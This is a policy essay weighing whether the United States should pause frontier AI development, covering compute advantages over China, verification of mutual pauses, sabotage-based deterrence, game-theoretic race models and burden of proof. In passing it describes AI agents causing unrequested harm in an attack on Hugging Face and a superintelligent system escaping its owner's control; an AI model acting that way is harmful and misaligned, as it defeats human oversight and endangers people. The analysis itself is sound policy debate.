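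He puts the total American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. Wang estimates roughly seven to one, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of the world's capacity at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, or about 6.4 to one. American companies divide their chips among several rival laboratories, so Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart.

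More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But 3.5 times the computing power does not make research 3.5 times faster, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates a speed-up of about 1.9 times when both laboratories have equally capable models, which is close to the square root of 3.5 (1.87). If research speed does grow with the square root of computing power, an American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart could use twice as much as that counterpart for research and keep the remaining 43 per cent for safety and security. Its research would be slower than it could be, but still about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's, so its lead would keep growing.

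The second part of the argument is continued use. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, as workers in the economy or as defenders of its networks. If China put half of its one unit of computing power into research, and a single American effort matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched the whole Chinese research effort separately, the ratio would fall only to 14 to 1.

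Parrack also thinks that racing wastes time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these setbacks. A rival could also erase an American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. A steadier pace would give them time to improve their security.

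The first of his three objections is that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. Three equal Chinese laboratories that combined their chips would have 86 per cent of the American laboratory's computing power and, by the square-root rule, 93 per cent of its research speed. The United States could respond by letting its own companies pool chips, but they compete fiercely and might need a change in the law. A pooled Chinese project would also leave fewer chips for Chinese companies and soldiers who wanted to use AI.

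The second objection is that export controls might fail. The nine-to-one ratio would then shrink, and a country that had slowed its research would have less of an advantage left. The risk depends on how long the slowdown lasts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's main chipmaker will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, so a pause of a few months would probably end before China could make enough advanced chips of its own, but a pause of several years might not. Washington could make a slowdown conditional on the controls working.

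Finally, the United States might misjudge the gap and fall behind. It could recover, because a country that paces keeps its chips and researchers. If it were three months behind and worked 1.9 times as fast as China, it would catch up in a little over three months. But US officials would first have to notice that they were behind, and they might not learn of a secret Chinese model until China was already using it.

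These are good reasons to think that pacing would give up little of the United States' military advantage. They are weaker support for a complete halt, because an advantage in research speed doesn't help while research is stopped. The argument about nine times as many AI workers also holds only if there is military work for them to do. In the Iran war, the American military was short of interceptors and could not find some hidden weapons, and extra copies of a model would not have solved either problem.

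### When months could be decisive

The strongest case against even a short unilateral pause is that AI may start to improve itself very quickly. A lead measured in months would then correspond to a much larger difference in capability. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader

2^(L/d)

times as capable. With a doubling every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. With a doubling every month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable.

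The timing of a pause could also matter more than its length. Suppose fast self-improvement begins once a model reaches a certain threshold, and that without a pause the United States would cross it in three months and China in nine. With a six-month American pause, both countries would cross it at the same time. With a 12-month pause, China would cross it six months earlier. If China's research became many times faster during those six months, the three-month recovery in Parrack's calculation would be impossible.

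According to Noahpinion's article, if the best model can hack any network that a weaker model defends, the country with the weaker model can neither protect its banks nor retaliate in kind. The article applies this only to a "large, sustained lead", which a single six-month pause would not normally produce.

AI does not yet seem to be speeding up AI research by that much. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rapid progress towards fully automated research has empirical support, but that it is less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. They put the doubling time at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity. At those rates, a six-month lead corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in software and 2.3 in cybersecurity. These are large differences for half a year, but far smaller than a factor of 64.

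People inside the companies are more worried. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination, according to IFP. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that one of Anthropic's founders thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as early as 2027. Company insiders can see unreleased models, so their opinion deserves weight, but neither the request nor the forecast measures how much faster research has become.

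In the best measurements from ordinary software development, finished releases rose far less than the amount of code, which is a reason for caution. AI research has a similar bottleneck because experiments need chips. A model that proposes a hundred experiments a day does not help much if the laboratory can run only five. But if models became better at choosing which five to run, research could speed up without more chips, and the record of the past two years would be a poor guide.

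A shortage of chips would also slow China if it crossed the threshold first. The more research AI does, the more the pace of research depends on how many copies a country can run, and the United States can run more. China would therefore be less likely to pull far ahead after a short US pause. The US advantage in chips would not help much, though, if the first country to cross needed only a few weeks to pull ahead.

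### What happened when Washington restricted its own models

Several times in 2026, the American government cut off, or tried to cut off, access to some of the best American models. These restrictions are a natural experiment, an unplanned event that resembles a test researchers would have liked to run.

Anthropic, the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. A dispute arose because it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to the Hindustan Times, which relays The New York Times, the company had cut 25 pages of restrictions to those two conditions, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still found them unacceptable. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign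 adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

In mid-July, the Air Force wrote to several large defence contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic products from software in weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business. About a month later, the Pentagon told them they did not have to do so immediately, though it could change the order again depending on the lawsuit.

The most abrupt restriction came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic released Fable 5, an adapted version of Mythos, on 9 June. Three days later the department sent the company a private letter restricting access by foreigners, including those living in the United States. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* attributes the order to a concern that users could get around the model's safeguards, and to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. *State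 control*, by Wang and Gewirtz, reports that the order also affected Mythos and that the government restored access for some users before others. Washington lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the letter.

The NSA kept testing Mythos despite the Pentagon's wider restrictions, and there is no public sign that it lost access. Its officials predicted that finding and fixing flaws in American military systems would become much harder without Mythos, but they still had the model when they made that argument. The recently departed official who spoke of "unilateral disarmament" was also describing a complete stop, which did not happen.

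The most visible effect was commercial. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reports that, according to some experts, the restrictions on Anthropic and a delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased demand for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2's low price also attracted customers. No official has publicly named a military operation that failed, or a network that stayed unprotected, because of the restrictions.

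The lack of reported failures is weak evidence that nothing was lost. The military would keep such a failure secret, the contractors' deadline never took effect, and 18 days is a short time. Users could also turn to OpenAI's or Google's models. More importantly, these orders took away existing models, which a pause in development would not do. A future pause could therefore give up less military advantage than the orders did, or much more if it lasted years and the models it prevented would have been far better.

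The episode is better evidence of how officials weighed the lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as arguing that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The government nonetheless accepted the loss of its most capable public model for over two weeks because of a security concern, and was ready to remove Anthropic's products from weapons because of a contract dispute. It evidently thought some things more important than a few weeks of access. Its later retreats suggest that officials also found the restrictions harmful, although pressure from industry or the lawsuit could explain the retreats equally well.

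### Unilateral, mutual and verified pauses

All the losses calculated so far come from a unilateral pause. In a mutual pause, the outcome depends on what the two countries agree to stop. If both froze development where they stood, the United States would keep the better model during the freeze, and China would have little reason to accept. If both agreed not to go beyond the best existing American model, China could catch up within months. The United States would lose its lead in models, but China could not overtake it while the agreement held. Once both armed forces had absorbed models of the same quality, any remaining advantage would come from data, training and the number of copies each side could run.

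Noahpinion argues that China is more likely to agree to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Anthropic makes a similar argument for tighter export controls, though it would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

The main military risk in a mutual pause is cheating. Suppose China secretly kept a quarter of its computing power working on new models during a 12-month pause. By the square-root rule, its research would continue at half speed, and it would gain six months, about as much as the present American lead. If inspectors discovered the project after four months and the United States then resumed development, China would have gained only two months. In general, a secret project that runs at a fraction *r* of normal speed for *m* months before detection gains *r* × *m* months. Inspectors therefore have some time to catch a violation,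 as long as they catch it well before the lead is gone.

Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has advised the American government, said in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not yet exist. He also thinks a treaty is unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it, and expects the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate directly after a deadly AI accident. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. If these measures aren't ready when an accident happens, the United States may have to choose between pausing alone and trusting a Chinese promise to pause that it cannot verify.

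## If a better model did bring dominance, would that favour racing?

The strong form of the security argument holds that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does not dispute this, but argues that such an advantage would make the race too dangerous to enter. The same premise can seem to imply that every great power should try to be first. A commission that advises the US Congress on China drew that conclusion in 2024, when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

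### Two premises and three dangers

Their first premise is that superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage. They say this would require a sudden jump in military capability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement, and the jump would have to defeat nuclear retaliation. Their second premise is that governments understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. A government that did not understand the stakes would have no reason to race.

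The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that understood the stakes would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It could use hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might not have grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to hurry. The project might stay secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

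The step about China's awareness is the weakest, because a government may take superintelligence seriously enough to spend billions on it but not seriously enough to bomb a nuclear power over it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also oppose racing, but they think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, and that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If they are right, the danger of war is low for most of the race and highest near the end, when the leading country would be least willing to stop.

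The second danger is that the winner loses control of its own system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the racers' premise makes it both worse and more likely. A system that can defeat any military can also defeat its owner's. And if dominance requires a sudden jump in capability, developers will have little time to test whether the methods that controlled the last system work on the new one. A race also tempts them to move people and computing power from safety research to improving capability.

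The third danger is a coup in the United States. Whoever commands the system, whether a company's chief executive or a few officials, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. They would also depend less on soldiers, who can refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, but working out how to do this would take time and public debate, and a hurried, secret project allows neither. Someone who favours racing can reply that a risk of tyranny in the United States is better than near-certain tyranny under an authoritarian winner. This is a good reason to prefer an American victory if somebody has to win, but it does not show that anybody has to win soon.

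Superintelligence would bring the second and third dangers however slowly it was developed, and a race increases them by leaving less time to prepare. Both dangers therefore give all countries a reason to go slowly. If China kept racing alone, an American pause would remove the danger of an American coup but not the danger of a Chinese system that nobody controls.

### With and without nuclear deterrence

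In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, because it still cannot safely attack a nuclear power. If AI breaks deterrence, they argue, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because threatened states will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate. For example, a state could hide a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate all of it at once, hoping the effect on the climate would harm the attacker too. Missile defence could not stop this, because the weapons would be detonated where they were stored.

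The evidence that a nuclear power could lose its ability to retaliate is weak, at least if that power stays alert, so the first half of the dilemma is more likely. The second half is also incomplete. If AI did break deterrence, the years before anyone won would be dangerous for all countries, but afterwards the winner would be much safer than the loser. A country that expects to survive those years still has a reason to want to win.

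Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge a middle case, in which a country with far better AI might win one war after another over third countries while every nuclear power's own territory stayed safe. This could happen because nuclear weapons deter only those attacks that a state would plausibly risk its own destruction to punish. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend itself but could no longer police the world, for example by preventing Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

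*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of advantage "subnuclear dominance" and distinguishes it from a "strategic monopoly", its term for a decisive strategic advantage. Its examples of subnuclear weapons include new kinds of drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. This kind of dominance is limited, because the stronger such a cyberweapon is, the riskier it is to use fully against a nuclear power. A nuclear power whose electricity, water and banks all failed in one night might decide that its survival was at stake and retaliate with nuclear weapons.

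Below that ceiling, the advantage could still be large. Suppose Tarn had nuclear weapons in the invented war over Orvia's port. Orvia could use better AI to sink the blockading ships, because Tarn would be unlikely to risk its cities for a foreign port, but Orvia could not march on Tarn's capital. A real great power might use such an advantage to protect an ally, control a sea route or decide the fate of Taiwan.

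The middle case gives opponents of a unilateral pause their strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on finding every submarine. But a smaller advantage justifies smaller risks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that without a decisive advantage the race has no end point, and a country that falls behind may catch up.

Rivals may not be able to tell which kind of advantage a project will produce, because better drones and a strategic monopoly could come from the same data centres. As Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack first, even if such a strike is technically impossible. A state that wanted only subnuclear dominance could still provoke the war that Katzke and Futerman fear.

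### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both an American race for monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. They expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It might then secretly interfere with the model's training, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers already face this threat from one another, because nobody can defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long. A project is in danger if even one capable rival finds it intolerable. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states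 to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakes an ordinary AI service for an attempt at superintelligence. If the arrangement worked, it would amount to a mutual pause on the most dangerous projects, enforced by threats instead of a treaty.

One objection is that sabotage may not work for long. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, but Iran went on enriching uranium after that attack. A developer can also keep copies of a model in several places, so if it loses a data centre, it loses computing power and time but not necessarily the model.

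Bombing would do more damage, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power is hard to believe. A state would also struggle to know when to carry it out, because AI usually improves in many small steps, none as obvious as a missile launch. It may start a war over a harmless project if it acts early, or be too late to stop its rival if it waits. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting thresholds for action among the problems with no tidy solution.

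The plan also needs much of the information that a treaty would need. Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium toothless because states have no way to verify it. But a government cannot decide to sabotage a project unless it knows what the project is building. They reply that a government can spy, and can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. That may be true, but inspectors who could tell a dangerous project from a harmless one could also monitor a treaty.

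Finally, secrecy and deterrence conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert attacks partly because training often goes wrong for innocent reasons, which helps conceal the attacker's involvement. But a developer that doesn't recognise sabotage has no reason to abandon its project. Developers may also mistake an ordinary software fault for an attack and retaliate against a country that did nothing. Failed training runs have already delayed OpenAI, so there would be many occasions for this mistake.

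Sabotage is more plausible as something frightened governments might try late in a race than as a reliable way to prevent one, but anyone planning to race still has to allow for it.

### Promising not to use the advantage

A leading country might instead persuade its rivals that they have nothing to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Patell and Guest think this would serve American interests, because a reassured rival has less reason to attack.

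A US promise not to dominate other countries is hard to believe. By the time the United States had the power to break it, the gains from doing so could be enormous, and the people in charge might have changed or might want different things once dominance was within reach. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help much, because a president who secretly planned to dominate the world would gladly spend the money too. Avoiding an early war is worth even more to him than to a peaceful president.

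A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it. If an aggressive president values dominance at 100 and his reputation at 10, he will break his word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. They recognise that a country strong enough to dominate the world might take the chips back, unless the host destroyed them first. They also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, and a mechanism that would cut the power to American military data centres if the United States struck first. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such limits today.

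Washington could take other steps sooner. It could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require earlier notice of covert operations. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep talking to Beijing. Patell and Guest doubt that any one of these steps would be enough, and warn that some could backfire. For example, special rules for AI-designed weapons would suggest that such weapons were coming.

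When a rival is unsure what AI will bring, a promise can help prevent a war without being fully convincing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance at all, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that it would use it to destroy the Chinese state. Together these make a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If American promises reduce the last figure to 40 per cent, the total falls to 10 per cent. A Chinese leader who would risk war to avoid a 15 per cent chance of disaster, but not a 10 per cent chance, would then hold back.

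American leaders have often signalled the reverse. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance", and in 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

### How the cost of a race changes the answer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. The table below starts from their numbers and adds two harms. *c* is the extra harm from a mutual race, such as rushed safety work and military crises. *d* is the extra harm to a country that races alone, which could include sabotage, a preventive attack or losing control of its system. Each cell gives the result for the United States first, then China.

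| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 − *d* |
| **United States races** | 4 − *d*, 0 | 2 − *c*, 2 − *c* |

If both costs are zero, the United States should race, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 when China holds back and 2 instead of 0 when China races.

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. The United States' expected payoff is 3*p* if it holds back and (4 − *d*)*p* + (2 − *c*)(1 − *p*) if it races, so the better choice depends on both costs.

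| Extra cost of a mutual race (*c*) | If racing alone has no extra cost (*d* = 0) | If racing alone costs 2 (*d* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always race | Hold back if *p* is above 67% |
| 1 | Always race | Hold back if *p* is above 50% |
| 1.5 | Always race | Hold back if *p* is above 33% |
| 3 | Race only if *p* is above 50% | Always hold back |

The first three rows of the right-hand column are what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and the worse a mutual race would be, the less trust it needs. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. On those numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that China will too. They chose the numbers to illustrate the game, so the 11 per cent is no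 better supported by evidence than the 67 per cent in the table.

The middle column shows that governments may still reject restraint even when a mutual race would be terrible. If racing alone looks safe and advantageous, each government wants to race until the harm from a mutual race exceeds 2. The game then becomes chicken, in which each side tries to make the other give way by convincing it that it will never stop. Warnings that a race would be a catastrophe could therefore make governments more stubborn, unless those governments also believed that winning alone would be dangerous. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins suggests that he does not see winning alone as dangerous.

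### The racers' replies

The first reply is that China may race whatever the United States does. If *p* is close to zero, the United States should race in every case in the table except the last row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that American behaviour affects China's. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They fear that American talk of a race could provoke a real one. Gao Wen's statement that development is paramount is consistent with their account, because a country can refuse to slow down without racing for superintelligence. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and Chinese companies might build superintelligence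 for commercial reasons even if their government did not plan to. The trust dilemma therefore supports a mutual pause much more strongly than a unilateral one.

The second reply is that nobody could verify a mutual pause. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and that inspectors could distinguish it from most civilian AI. They base this on earlier research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a technology's military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart and it is not spread throughout the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets. They are writing about AI in general, and the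 largest training projects may be easier to monitor. But those projects have become harder to distinguish from other AI since 2024, because AI models now do a growing share of AI research, and a data centre full of automated researchers may look from outside like one serving customers. Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Imperfect verification would be enough if it made each side confident enough to pass the threshold in the table, which is much easier at 33 per cent than at 67.

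The third reply is that being second could be worse than the dangers of racing. In a supporting example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If both outcomes are equally disastrous, the United States should build it. But the example leaves out other risks that could reverse this conclusion. If there is also a separate 15 per cent chance that the American project starts a catastrophic war, the total risk of building is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, and restraint becomes slightly safer. Racing may also fail to bring victory, the first of the three risks in the title of Rendall and colleagues' paper. On the other hand, if being left behind is worth −2 in the table instead of 0, with *c* at 1 and *d* at 2, the trust needed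 for restraint rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A government that expects a victorious China to end its independence has good reason to demand strong proof that China has stopped.

Advocates of racing, such as Aschenbrenner, also argue that a lead would give time to make superintelligence safe. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman's argument raises another problem, since a lead long enough for much safety work would also give China more reason to attack. A related argument for racing is that researchers need powerful models, both to study and to help with the research, before they can learn to control stronger ones. That is a good reason to keep developing models, but researchers could study each new model for longer if nobody were in a hurry to build the next.

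Sarah Kreps argues that speed could make the world safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other's progress, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, replies that companies are already cutting corners on safety because they are competing. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on transparency, but a government that believes the winner will dominate the world has a strong reason to hide how close it is to AGI.

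Rendall and colleagues recommend that a country share what it learns about making AI safe, which it can do without trusting anybody. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans too. Sharing safety research would reduce the harm if a race happened anyway, but it would also lower *c* and *d* in the table, and so make racing somewhat more attractive to both sides.

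## Who bears the burden of proof?

The side with the burden of proof must support its claim with evidence, and it loses if that evidence is too weak. The dispute over a pause depends on forecasts that nobody can check yet, so the result may depend on which side has the burden.

In an ordinary argument, the burden of proof usually falls on the person who makes the claim. Courts also set how strong the proof must be. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while someone suing over a broken contract usually has to show only that their account is more likely than not to be true. Governments assign the burden differently depending on the product. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but for many everyday products the government must show harm before it can ban them.

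### Three grounds that disagree

One common rule is that whoever proposes a change should justify it. A pause would need a new law, so under this rule Sanders and Casar have to make the case for it. But supporters of a pause can reply that the real change is the arrival of models that can do what no earlier model could, such as breaking into Britain's hardest simulated network, and that a pause would keep things as they are. Both descriptions are accurate, so the rule does little to settle who bears the burden of proof.

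Another rule puts the burden on whoever holds the evidence. In England, a driver accused of having no licence must produce one, because that is much easier than making the police prove that no licence exists. Officials know how well Maven works with and without Claude, and which networks Mythos has entered, but the public doesn't. By this rule, officials should prove the military claims. AI companies know the most about the dangers, because they have the unreleased models and the records of what went wrong. A chief executive who asks for a slowdown should therefore publish what alarmed him.

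The third ground is the harm a wrong decision would do, which is why prosecutors face such a high standard. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If the probability of guilt is *g*, the expected harm is 10(1 − *g*) from convicting and *g* from acquitting. The jury should convict only if *g* is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

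In the debate over a pause, each side thinks the other's error would be the irreversible one. Opponents fear that a rival would become too powerful to resist, while supporters fear losing control of an AI. A pause has the advantage that a government can lift it, though the government cannot recover the lost months. People can't use irreversibility to decide who bears the burden of proof without first estimating the dangers they disagree about.

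### Why officials should name an objective and a mechanism

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He does not estimate either risk or explain what the winner of the race would gain, beyond dominance and a more lethal and efficient force. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the strategy as resting on "a single premise", that whichever side learns and fields AI fastest will win.

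Inside the Pentagon, Hegseth also puts the burden of proof on those who want to adopt AI more slowly. An office that denies a data request from the department's AI chief has seven days to justify the denial. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law. Officers who want to move faster report results afterwards instead of having to give reasons first.

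A secretary's order to his subordinates doesn't need a long argument, and this one has a classified annex that may contain more. Some of its instructions are sensible whatever happens to AI development. For example, making offices share their data addresses the main obstacle that CSET found in ammunition supply and flight planning. But most of the speed Hegseth demands is in adopting models. He wants the department to have the latest ones within 30 days of their public release, and it could meet that deadline for every existing model during a pause in AI development. So even if the fastest adopter wins, a pause wouldn't necessarily make the United States lose.

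When Orvia's parliament debates a pause, an admiral could say that speed wins. Or she could say that Tarn will have enough minelayers by autumn to close the port, that the current model misses most of them among the fishing boats, and that the next model should find enough of them to keep the port open. The second claim specifies an objective and a mechanism. It may be wrong, but members of parliament can ask how many minelayers the current model misses, whether more patrol aircraft would work as well, and how long a delay the navy could tolerate. They could also ask her to run both models on the same old radar records.

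Companies' financial interests are another reason to ask for details. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article by Arbel and Tokson (2026), describes how a technology trade group and a lobbyist cited the race with China to support a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The companies they represent would save money if Congress agreed. That is a good reason not to accept the argument on a company's word, though it does not make the argument false.

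Invoking security can also end a debate before anyone has compared costs and benefits. The law professors Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, who said that a country that falls behind on AI will "fall behind everywhere". If the alternative to racing is slavery, no safety benefit could justify a pause. Arbel and Tokson point out that governments do weigh costs and benefits for prescription drugs, toxic chemicals and cars, although leading in those industries is valuable too.

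Arbel and Tokson's main objection is that no country can win an AI race permanently unless it conquers its rival, destroys the rival's ability to do AI research, or credibly threatens annihilation. They think officials who want one of these should say so openly. Without such steps, a leader's knowledge spreads to its rivals. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. But competitors learned from the release that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

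They are right that anyone who relies on permanent victory should explain how it would happen. But they go too far in saying that a temporary lead brings "only minimal rewards". A navy with a one-year lead could win a war fought during that year. They also expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit self-improving AI, but this forecast is as uncertain as the one they dispute. Their more modest claim, that American superiority in AI is useful "on the margin", is easier to defend and gives opponents of a pause something to measure.

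### Why a state cannot wait for proof

Opponents of a pause can fairly object to a standard of proof as high as a criminal court's. A court that lacks proof can acquit the defendant and move on, but a government that waits for proof of a rival's new weapon may get it only when the rival uses the weapon. Because rivals hide their programmes, and people inside a government may disagree about the little they can see, an intelligence agency that reported only what it could prove would be useless as a source of warning.

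Supporters of a pause have their own burden of showing that the danger is real and that a pause would reduce it. The July attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents can do serious harm that nobody asked for. Amodei's fear of a far more capable swarm is a forecast, and outsiders can't check most of what it relies on. Claims about safety can also end a debate, because no military disadvantage could justify rejecting a pause if the alternative is human extinction.

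Supporters of a pause should also explain how it would reduce the danger, including what researchers would do with the extra year and why nobody else would build the same system in the meantime. A unilateral pause could even increase the danger if it gave the lead to a less careful developer. Some supporters also have a commercial interest, since rules that slow everyone down may protect the companies already in the lead.

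### Three wrong estimates

The best-known example of waiting too comfortably is the Soviet atomic bomb. In 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union might have a bomb by mid-1950 but that mid-1953 was the most probable date. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949, almost four years before that date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that the CIA had repeated its estimate five days before the test. Its analysts gave the mid-1953 date again three weeks after the test, which they had not yet heard about (Burr, 2009).

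The analysts had evidence that should have worried them. A chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for making uranium metal. The United States produced three to five tons a year. The shipments implied that Soviet factories could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed too little uranium for this, and they believed that Western export controls were holding the programme back. They also assumed the Soviets would take about as long as the American project had, although the Soviets had spies in it and knew from the start that a bomb would work.

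Anyone who relies on chip export controls to keep China behind should take the history of the Soviet bomb seriously, but that history is weaker support for racing. Better use of the available evidence would have improved the forecast, but an accurate forecast alone would not have stopped the Soviets from building the bomb.

In February 1960, American intelligence agencies made the opposite error when they forecast how many intercontinental missile launchers the Soviet Union would have. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the forecasts with the numbers that later analysis established.

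| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' forecast of how many missiles the Soviets would have deployed by mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. They had seen the Soviets testing a large missile and assumed that many would follow, but the missile was too cumbersome and the Soviets deployed only a few. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites, which it did not share until an intelligence committee demanded its evidence. Analysts then examined about 95 possible locations, and the only one they confirmed was the known test range.

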